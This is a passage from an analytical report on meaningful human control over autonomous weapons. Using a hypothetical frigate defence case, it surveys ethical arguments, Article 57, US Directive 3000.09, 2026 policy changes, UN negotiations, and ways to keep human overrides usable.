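Sharkey would reject the captain's arrangement because he wants a person to deliberate about a target before any attack. Article 36 also considers it insufficient for people only to set a weapon's parameters, though it allows a single attack to include several target objects. It might accept the frigate's hour of automatic fire if the hour counted as one attack. Counting it that way seems hard to justify, because the captain did not know whether any target would appear, and the same reasoning could make a month of automatic fire one attack.

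The ICRC's proposal depends more on the circumstances. As Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise it, the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design. It would permit others under strict constraints, including human supervision and the power to veto. The captain's narrow permission meets much of this standard, but the officer's veto comes too late to stop any single shot.

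One argument for having a person judge each attack is that machines and people make different mistakes. Even if a weapon made fewer errors than soldiers on average, it could make a disastrous one that any soldier would have avoided. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person who looked at the jet at 02:40 might have noticed smoke, or heard the pilot on an emergency frequency.

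But a person can catch such a mistake only with enough time and a clear view of what is happening. The *Vincennes* crew had minutes and still shot down an airliner. When there is no time, requiring a person to judge each attack means not firing at all. Under that rule, the missile at 02:20 would probably have hit the frigate.

Some critics of autonomous weapons accept permission given in advance in some cases. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired, described to diplomats a group of weapons that "Sense and React to Military Objects". These weapons repeat a few fixed actions in predictable, uncluttered surroundings, with very little risk to civilians, while people watch them constantly and can shut them down quickly. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote this description in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020) and conclude that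 such defences raise few ethical or legal problems. The frigate fits the description fairly well, so the dispute is partly about how many other weapons do.

A different argument concerns human dignity and would apply even to a weapon that never made mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks a person, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that there is nothing disrespectful about a lion hunting its prey, and that the same is true of a robot attacking an enemy combatant. Amoroso and Tamburrini think Burri's reply treats a decision to kill as merely a check on whether the target is legitimate.

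Nobody owes respect to a missile, but the captain's permission also fits a piloted enemy jet that comes in low and fast from the north-east. This argument therefore seems to affect the captain, because the ship would kill the pilot without anyone deciding to kill that pilot in particular. An artillery crew that shells a position out of sight does not decide about particular people either, so anyone who makes the argument needs to explain why the shelling is acceptable.

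McFarland sensibly suggests that people who find the argument from dignity persuasive can require a minimum of human involvement for that reason, without claiming that the weapon would otherwise be out of control.

### A strict rule with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini take a position between the two camps. They think control is meaningful only if a human acts as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, can be held responsible in court for an unlawful attack, and is the moral agent behind any decision that affects people's lives or property.

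Their general rule is strict. A person must choose the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions (levels 1 and 2 on Sharkey's scale), unless states have agreed on an exception. Each exception would take the form of an "if-then" rule that depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that learns, loiters or works in a swarm would generally need more human control. They suggest these starting points:

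- Approval of a target that a program has selected may be enough for planned strikes, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas.
- A veto may be enough for weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming shells and missiles.
- Limits set in advance are not enough, unless they restrict space and time so tightly that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human.

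The frigate's permission does not clearly fit any of these. The weapon could attack a piloted jet, so the permission is not purely for defence against objects. The captain could raise the minimum speed to exclude jets, but this would also exclude the many anti-ship missiles that fly no faster than a jet. Because the officer cannot veto individual shots in time, the captain has to rely on the exception for very tight limits.

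Amoroso and Tamburrini give two examples. In the first, a person fires a group of homing missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that they don't all hit the same tank. They attribute the choice of targets to the person, because it hardly matters which missile hits which tank. In the second, an operator draws a "kill box" on a map and fires Brimstone, a British missile that can search the box for targets. The operator believes that the box contains valid targets, but the missile picks one. They see a gap between the operator's decision and the choice of target and would not allow this use, though they call the case borderline. Britain's air force had to modify an earlier, purely autonomous Brimstone so that people could select targets by laser, because using the autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

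Neither the captain nor the Brimstone operator knows which object the weapon will hit. A kill box on land may also contain a tractor or a bus, but very little except a missile will fly low and fast towards the frigate through a sector that friendly aircraft have orders to avoid. The captain has therefore left almost as little of the choice of target to the software as the person who fired at the tanks did. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not discuss such a case, but on that reasoning the narrow permission could qualify for the exception and the broad one could not.

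Getting states to agree on the list looks much harder. A country with a new kind of defence would need the consent of other states, perhaps including one preparing to attack it. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that exceptions for systems like Phalanx and Iron Dome will make a strict general rule easier to accept, but they admit that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, have opposed binding rules.

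### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this into two conditions for a system, by which they mean a machine and the people and procedures around it.

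**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons. If the captain has a reason to spare airliners, the system should behave differently when an airliner appears.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to see that others could justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

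Neither condition requires anyone to be able to stop the machine at the last second, so an automatic defence could meet both. An arrangement with a person at the controls could fail both if that person presses a button whenever a light comes on, because they would not understand the effects and the weapon would fire whatever the target was. The *Vincennes* crew had full authority over their missiles, but their actions did not respond to the most important fact, that the aircraft was civilian.

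Under the narrow permission, the frigate responds to most of the captain's reasons. It fires at missiles but not at high airliners or slow helicopters. The system also includes the order that keeps friendly aircraft away and an officer who switches the defence off after hearing of a straying jet. The captain understands the equipment and knows that the ship's actions are the captain's responsibility, which also satisfies the tracing condition.

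The loss of the jet is a failure of tracking in one case, but it does not prove that the whole arrangement lacked control, just as one mistake does not prove that a person cannot respond to reasons. How the mistake came about matters more. If the pilot had reported the damage at 02:30 and the news had no way to reach the ship, the system was unable to respond to an obviously relevant fact.

The broad permission fails the tracking condition badly. The presence of civilians on an aircraft is a decisive reason not to shoot it down, but the permission applies whether or not civilians are aboard. It may also fail the tracing condition. If the captain had inherited the permission from a predecessor, and nobody on board could say what it would allow the weapon to hit, there might be no one who understood it. A captain who did understand it would meet the tracing condition, but would be reckless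 to leave it in force.

Understanding can also be split between people. Before Patriot shot down the Tornado, programmers knew Patriot's criteria, and its crew knew something about the local situation. Unless someone could combine what they knew, the system failed the tracing condition even though everyone in the chain was human.

The main difficulty with the test is that tracking is a matter of degree, and the two conditions do not specify how responsive a weapon must be. It is also unclear whose reasons count. A weapon that carries out a murderous commander's plan responds very well to that commander's reasons. Limiting the test to morally relevant reasons avoids this result, but then people cannot agree on whether a weapon is under control until they agree on whom it may attack. This matters less for the frigate, because almost everyone would want it to stop missiles and spare airliners.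 The captain's hour probably meets both conditions for meaningful control, if a warning about the jet could have reached the officer.

### Who is to blame for the jet

If the officer at the console could not have stopped the shot, it would be unfair to blame the officer for failing to stop it. The officer lacked the capability that Devitt lists as a condition of responsibility. But people can be responsible for something they did earlier, as a driver who sets out with bad brakes is responsible for a crash that nobody could have avoided by then. For the jet, this spreads the possible blame as follows:

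| Person | What they could have changed | What they could be blamed for |
|---|---|---|
| Officer at the console | Whether the system stayed on | Ignoring a warning about the jet |
| Captain | The conditions, and whether to switch on | Relying on an order that a damaged aircraft might not be able to obey |
| Air controller | The jet's route, and what the ship knew | Failing to tell the ship |
| Engineers | How the system treats an aircraft that gives no reply | Hiding a known fault |

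Burri thinks this deals with the problem of responsibility. On her view, a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where it is possible to establish that its attacks will be morally permissible, and a commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the harm it causes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that commanders can always know this. They draw on the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that a commander controls an outcome if giving an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and withholding the order would prevent it. The captain's order reliably makes the ship fire at missiles, but the ship may also fire at other things if the real situation differs from the one the captain had in mind. In a crowded battle with fast-moving machines on both sides, a commander may have little basis for assuming that the two will match.

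A commander might then plead that nobody could have foreseen the weapon's error. The engineers could say that they could not test every situation, and the person supervising could say that their role was very limited. All of these defences may be sound, in which case nobody is guilty of an act that would have been a war crime if a soldier had chosen it. Some writers suggest that the state should pay for the damage regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation serves a different purpose from punishment, which condemns the act and is aimed at individuals.

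Hepworth and colleagues think that people exaggerate this gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. Such a chain does always exist, but it doesn't follow that anyone in it did something wrong. If the captain, the controller and the engineers all took reasonable care, the loss of the jet may be an accident for which nobody deserves blame, as happens in wars without autonomous weapons. It is more troubling if a state sets up the arrangement so that no one ever knows enough to be guilty.

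The opposite danger is that the wrong person is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure he or she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. This at least partly describes the Patriot director, who had less than ten seconds to abort but for whom an Army board recommended a reprimand. Devitt holds that people in this position are not responsible if their reduced role has taken away their freedom to decide, their awareness of the situation and their ability to act.

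Amoroso and Tamburrini call their second human role an "accountability attractor", but an officer with no time to intervene can also attract blame, so having a named person on watch does not show that the person had control. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem only because they also require that person to act as a fail-safe. The officer on the frigate can do that for the run of engagements, by switching the system off, but not for any single shot. The captain knew this at 02:00 and switched the system on anyway, so the captain has to answer for the individual shots.

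## What law and military policy require

The frigate's captain is legally as well as morally responsible. Treaty law contains little about automated weapons specifically. The closest it comes to requiring an override is one clause of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that protects civilians in wars between states. Armed forces also have their own policies, which are more specific about weapons that fire by themselves but much easier for a government to change.

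### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of the protocol sets out the precautions an attacker must take. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Article 57(2)(b) applies after that decision. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

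The protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence, so it covers air defence. Article 57 protects civilians, such as the passengers of an airliner that strayed towards the frigate, but not the attacker's own forces. The pilot of the damaged friendly jet depends instead on the navy's rules of engagement.

The part about verifying targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the part about cancelling does not specify who is responsible. This hardly matters when gunners look at each aircraft, because whoever sees a mistake can usually stop firing. If software chooses the target and nobody is watching, it is unclear to whom a mistake could become apparent.

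Read literally, the duty begins only when a person learns something, so a force could avoid it by not looking. The drafters can hardly have wanted that. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, and it makes more sense to read the two duties together. On that reading, a commander should, where feasible, keep someone watching who can stop the weapon.

Engineers can also build part of the check into the weapon. A missile that turns away when its seeker finds a bus instead of a tank has in effect suspended the attack, even though nobody knew about the bus. But software can catch only the mistakes that someone specified in advance. The same missile would probably not detect an ambulance stopped beside the tank.

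When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. This is fair to an officer who has 3 seconds to stop an interceptor. It is less satisfactory as a general rule, because a designer can remove the duty by leaving out the antenna that would receive an order to cancel.

If nobody can cancel an attack after launch, the operators have to meet every legal requirement before launch. This was the case for the Molniya drones sent to Zaporizhzhia. It is also the case for an artillery crew firing an ordinary shell, but the shell lands within a minute or two, near the point where the crew aimed it. When a drone searches for its own target, circumstances have more time to change before it strikes.

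### States outside the protocol

Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not. The protocol therefore does not bind the countries that developed Patriot, Aegis, Iron Dome and Harpy.

These countries still have some duty under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have joined. A 2005 ICRC study concluded that it requires every party to a conflict to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. Some states resist such conclusions. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye said that it did not accept the talks' wording as settled customary law, and that the word "must" referred only to obligations each state already had. This account comes from an automatic transcript published by the UN.

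### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to the whole department, from a weapon's design to its use, but excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber weapons.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Patriot in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon under this policy, even with two soldiers at the console.

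A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but all tanks of a given model are not. The software may find targets, rank them, show them to the operator and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to engage.

The classification depends on whether operators chose particular targets or gave standing authorisation to attack a class of targets, so the same munition can be classified either way. A missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that its seeker will find only the targets they selected. If the crew fires it into an area to look for any tank, the missile selects the target itself.

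Designers must build both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and "the use of force" could mean one shot or a night of automatic defence. The judgement can come from a commander instead of the operator. The US Navy could therefore argue that a captain who wrote the frigate's narrow permission at 02:00 had exercised all the judgement the directive requires.

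An "operator-supervised" weapon must let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard is looser than requiring a veto over every shot. If one mistaken hit counts as acceptable damage, being able to stop the whole system before a second would meet the standard. The definition also sets no specific time for intervention.

| How the weapon fires | Category in the directive | Special senior review |
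|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each target or specific group | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It selects equipment targets in local defence against a sudden or mass attack, and an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| It selects targets for other lethal attacks, and an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Usually yes |
| It selects targets for lethal attacks, and no operator can intervene | Autonomous | Yes |

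"Usually" in the table allows for a further exemption, for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against equipment targets.

The bottom row shows that the directive allows weapons that work under standing authorisation alone, with no human veto, if senior officials approve them. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

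### Limits that the weapon must respect

For engagements that nobody supervises, the directive requires testing and training to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

A drone therefore may not fly past its area in search of a target. If it reaches the edge of that area and jamming has cut the link, it cannot request operator input, so it has to end the engagement. But this rule alone does not require a drone to stop when it loses the link. It may keep searching within its time and area if its operators intended it to do so by itself.

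The directive's rule on limits also does not help when a wrong target meets every condition. The damaged jet met all of the captain's conditions, so nothing would have made the frigate's system stop or seek human input. The duty in Article 57, by contrast, depends on what the target really is. A weapon could fully comply with the directive's rule and still hit something that a well-informed person would have been required to spare.

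Weapons that use AI must also meet the department's ethical principles. One of these calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a system-level stop for every AI weapon, but the principle does not specify whether a person must operate the stop or how quickly it must work.

### The lighter review for defence

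Supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from the senior review if they select and engage materiel (military equipment) to protect places or vehicles with people in them. They still need testing, training and a legal review. The exemption is easy to justify for a missile, because it has no one inside and a ship's crew may die if the ship cannot fire at it fast enough. It isn't obvious that this reasoning extends to a piloted jet, although a jet is also equipment.

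The exemption depends on supervision when supervision is weakest, because the operator is likely to have too little time or too many targets. An operator who can only switch the system off may satisfy the directive's definition, so the policy can treat a weapon as supervised even when the standing authorisation is the only approval for each shot.

The exemption can be justified for defence at sea with narrow settings, but it also covers a battery near a civilian air route, where it is harder to justify. Airliners there depend on the testing, the local settings and the rules of engagement for protection.

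Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a department official declined to comment on individual weapons. The lack of known cases could mean that the review discourages developers, most weapons qualify for an exemption, or the approvals are secret. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

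### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the US military approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The military did not announce the change, but Bloomberg News obtained the document in June and reported on it in an article that NDTV republished.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

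In this report's terms, this is a move from case-by-case approval towards a veto, or possibly towards less than a veto, because a person who monitors a system can see what it is doing but may not be able to stop it. The chapter describes a possible future, so it does not authorise any weapon, but officers and suppliers can learn from it which direction to prepare for.

Other parts of the doctrine are more cautious. They warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, hold commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use, and call for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help with this, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine.

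A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. If "in the loop" means approving each engagement, the first claim does not fit Patriot, which crews typically run in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The statement may still be accurate if the official did not count Patriot's older software as AI, or regarded switching on the automatic mode as the critical decision. The definitions are so flexible that the public can learn very little from the statement about who decides on a particular shot.

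### The order to update the directive

In early June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Bloomberg, his memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

That period ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No public report of a revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, but one could still exist, since the April doctrine went unreported for two months. The 2023 text remains the safest guide to the policy, though it may no longer be in force.

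An update that altered a few definitions could change the policy a great deal. If a class of targets counted as a "specific target group", many weapons that now need senior review would become semi-autonomous and no longer need it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them, while people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

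On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to be operating at a basic level. Its planners must consult Congress by the end of December and propose a commander by 7 January.

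A new command of this kind needs legislation, although according to the memorandum the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time. The planners also want the command to have powers like those of the Army or Navy to buy equipment and train people. Under Directive 3000.09, the services must design weapons for human judgement, certify that operators are trained to exercise it, and submit autonomous weapons for senior review. If the command took over some of these duties, it would be responsible both for spreading autonomous weapons quickly and for applying a policy that can delay them.

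### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can set limits too. Anthropic, an American AI company, provides software for the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used it in operations against Iran. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the company insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic also held that humans should make the final decision to use force.

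These are separate demands. Better software could resolve the objection about reliability, and tests could show whether it had. Better software would not remove the demand that a human make the final decision, which is closer to requiring case-by-case approval. That demand goes further than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons if the right officials approve them. The Pentagon can therefore truthfully say that it follows its policy on human judgement and still reject Anthropic's terms.

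Amodei's argument is strongest for software that nobody can test across the situations it will meet in war. A supplier's conditions create a practical difficulty for the Pentagon, because a commander needs to know before a battle what the equipment will do and who may decide to use it. They also raise a question of authority, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for its rules on force. A company is still entitled to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, but this gives limited protection because the refusal covers only its own software and another supplier may accept the work.

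### Britain's policy

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries would not accept the same limits. He said this was consistent with the policy, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos.

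Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) gives a different account of the same report, in which British officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. The policy's wording seems to allow Carns's reading. "Context-appropriate involvement" does not clearly require a person to choose each target, so a minister could argue that setting the conditions in advance is appropriate in a fast attack. That would be very different from the assurance to Parliament, quoted by Article 36 in 2013, that weapons would always be under human control.

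Britain has since changed government. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI", but this does not show whether it shares Carns's view on removing the human. Whatever the government decides, Article 57 still binds Britain, subject to its declaration about what is practically possible.

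### What the UN experts agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a final report with elements for a possible international instrument, according to its chair's statement to a United Nations preparatory meeting.

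The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A weapon still fits that description if a person sets the target parameters beforehand.

On the last day, the chair explained that the group understood the description to depend on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, a formation that personnel have picked out themselves is a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it determines which objects belong to that class, it counts as autonomous. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction, even though governments disagree widely on what the law should require.

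On this understanding, the frigate's automatic defence counts as an autonomous weapon under both the narrow and the broad permission. Patriot also seems to count, even when its crew has chosen semi-automatic mode, because it can fire without them. Fitting this description does not make a weapon unlawful.

The experts' summer draft put further limits on such weapons. According to an ICRC working paper (2026), paragraph 32 prohibited their use where the user could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control, with four practical measures. Another provision called for the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates kept revising the report until the final evening, so the adopted wording may differ.

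The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate would probably rule out the frigate's broad permission, which is a form of blanket pre-authorisation. The narrow permission is much easier to justify, provided that the sector really is clear.

In 2025 the chair of the talks raised the issue of whether human control can consist entirely of permission given in advance. The chair asked delegations whether "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could be indirect and take place before a weapon selects and engages a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the question.

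In September 2026, Türkiye said it understood the fourth measure in paragraph 36 to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had "previously authorized". It added that references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. No other delegation spoke when the chair asked for further comments, but this is poor evidence that they agreed, since the meeting was about to break up for more work on the text.

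The ICRC wanted any binding instrument to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, while a bridge or a petrol station may become a military target because of how an army uses it. This limit suits permission given in advance, because a sensor may be able to recognise a tank but can rarely detect who has been using a bridge.

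### The November 2026 conference

The experts' report went to a review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026. Many states supported a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

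Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed such rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and that the conference settled on "develop" instead.

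The result is a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The instrument could become a binding protocol or a set of guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The new mandate goes further than the vague one from the previous conference in 2021, which was only to consider proposals over ten days of meetings, but it doesn't restrict any weapon.

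### The case for a treaty and the case against

States that want binding rules argue that general law leaves too much unsettled. Article 57 is a good example, because it requires an attacker to cancel a mistaken attack but does not clearly require anyone to watch for the mistake. A treaty could settle that by requiring a working link to the weapon, or by limiting how long the weapon may search without one.

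Their supporters also argue against delay. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that forces could make these weapons part of ordinary practice before any rules exist. Bode and Watts's history of air defence gives this warning some support. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office is also concerned that armed groups and criminals could get weapons that target people as these become easier to obtain. A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could reduce the supply of such weapons.

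Opponents of a treaty reply that the law of war already applies to every weapon. Türkiye wants the experts' text to remain a record of what states agree on, not become a step towards a treaty. It also wants to protect legitimate research and avoid any duty to share source code or training data. In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support. Carns's argument about adversaries also counts against a treaty, because a country that accepts a limit may face an enemy that does not.

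That last argument is strongest for defensive weapons, because a navy that gave up automatic fire could lose ships to an enemy that kept it. It is weaker for a drone that hunts for targets in a town, because civilians remain legally protected even if the enemy disregards their safety. A treaty could treat the two cases differently, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's list of exceptions would.

Verification is harder because a single setting may determine whether a weapon waits for approval or fires by itself. In 2003 the Patriot director apparently did not know which mode his own batteries were in, so a foreign inspector would have little chance of finding out. Some limits are easier to check afterwards, such as whether a drone had an antenna for communicating with its operator, so a rule about communication links would be easier to enforce than a rule about how carefully an operator was watching.

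States could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could veto the text. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations that year, and noted that governments had concluded the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the convention. But if Austria, Brazil and New Zealand signed such a treaty and the United States and Russia did not, it would not change the rules for Patriot, Aegis and the Molniya.

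## Ways to keep an override usable and a permission narrow

Armed forces can improve an override without a treaty by changing equipment, procedures and training so that an officer is more likely to respond in time (*p*) and more likely to catch a mistake (*h*). If no officer could respond in time, these changes achieve little. The force then has to narrow the permission, so that fewer wrong targets meet its conditions and the weapon can hit fewer of them before somebody notices.

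### Giving the officer more time

Earlier warning lengthens the override window. If an aircraft detects the fast missile in the earlier example at 40 kilometres instead of 25 and passes on the track, the officer has 19 seconds instead of 3, and *p* rises from about 1 per cent to about 90. This requires an aircraft in the air and a data link that an enemy may jam. Shared warnings can also spread mistakes, as they did before Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The only field evidence that extra time helps is Riggs's account of how Alpha Battery used it to check the second F/A-18.

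Software can also give the officer more time by delaying the launch. The officer has 58 seconds against the slower missile only if the ship waits until the last useful moment to fire, and that may leave no time for a second shot. Suppose that each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the others, and that the ship needs 20 seconds to see a miss and fire again. With time for two shots, the ship destroys the missile 91 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one. A sensible compromise is to launch 20 seconds before the last useful moment, which keeps the second shot and leaves the officer 38 seconds, enough to finish a check more than 99 times in 100. Against the fast missile, the ship has no time for a second shot even if it launches at once.

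These figures come from calculations, not tests. However, the RAF board found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado, which gives some support for waiting.

An abort command gives the user more time after launch (8 seconds in the fast-missile example), but using it loses an interceptor. The gain also depends on a fast link to the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. In this example, a delay of 5 seconds would cut *p* from a little over half to about 15 per cent.

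The *Gettysburg*'s near miss in December 2024 may have been a successful abort. The cruiser's second missile "deactivated before impact", according to The Washington Times (2025). Fox News, citing an unnamed source soon after the incident, reported that the missile passed within 100 feet of a jet taking evasive action. The Navy was examining at the time whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. If the crew did so, this is a rare public example of an override that worked after launch, but neither account establishes who or what deactivated the missile.

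### Helping the officer catch a mistake

Extra seconds are of little use to an officer who sees only the software's conclusion. Boulanin and colleagues cite advice from human–robot interaction research that displays should help operators understand the wider situation. Displays could also show, perhaps by colour, how accurate each piece of information is likely to be. An officer deciding whether to veto an engagement would probably benefit most from seeing the evidence against the machine's choice. The display could have noted, beside the label "anti-radiation missile", that the Tornado was descending towards a friendly air base.

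The display should also show when a sensor has failed. The lack of a friendly reply means little if the equipment that sends the request is broken. On *Gettysburg*, a new watch had just taken over and did not know that the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had malfunctioned. The Washington Times reports that the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have indicated that they were friendly.

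Skitka found that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they do not check, which gives some support to showing them the evidence. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising his US Army Ranger platoon to fire at what he believed were enemy fighters in Afghanistan in 2009. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his own account, the radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all agreed, so it is unclear what the software would have flagged.

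More evidence also takes longer to read. Suppose that a better display raises *h* from 60 to 80 per cent but lengthens the typical check from 10 to 12 seconds. The chance of stopping a wrong engagement (*p* times *h*) changes as follows:

| Window | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 30% | 29% |
| 15 s | 47% | 54% |
| 20 s | 55% | 68% |

With a 10-second window, the fuller display makes no useful difference, so a designer would do better to show one decisive fact than six relevant ones.

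An intermediate mode would let the officer deal with one doubtful track while the automatic defence continued against the rest. Patriot offered few such "decision leverage points", as Hawley calls them. A "hold this track" button would help because an officer can press it in a second or two and then spend ten seconds judging the track. But if the track is a missile, the ship may by then have lost its chance to intercept it.

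The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a similar recommendation in 2004. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the board wanted Patriot to move towards giving operators "awareness and control of engagement processes". This was expert advice given after two accidents and was not based on a trial. Extra settings can go wrong, as in 2003, when an order to make launchers "ready" in an improvised middle mode released a shot. A console could guard against this by showing what a command will do before anyone confirms it, such as "ready will launch at track 12".

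### Training on false targets

Better displays and modes still depend on a crew that expects the machine to be wrong sometimes. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard", and the Defense Science Board asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares warn that replaying the false tracks of 2003 in training is not enough, because the next war will produce different ones.

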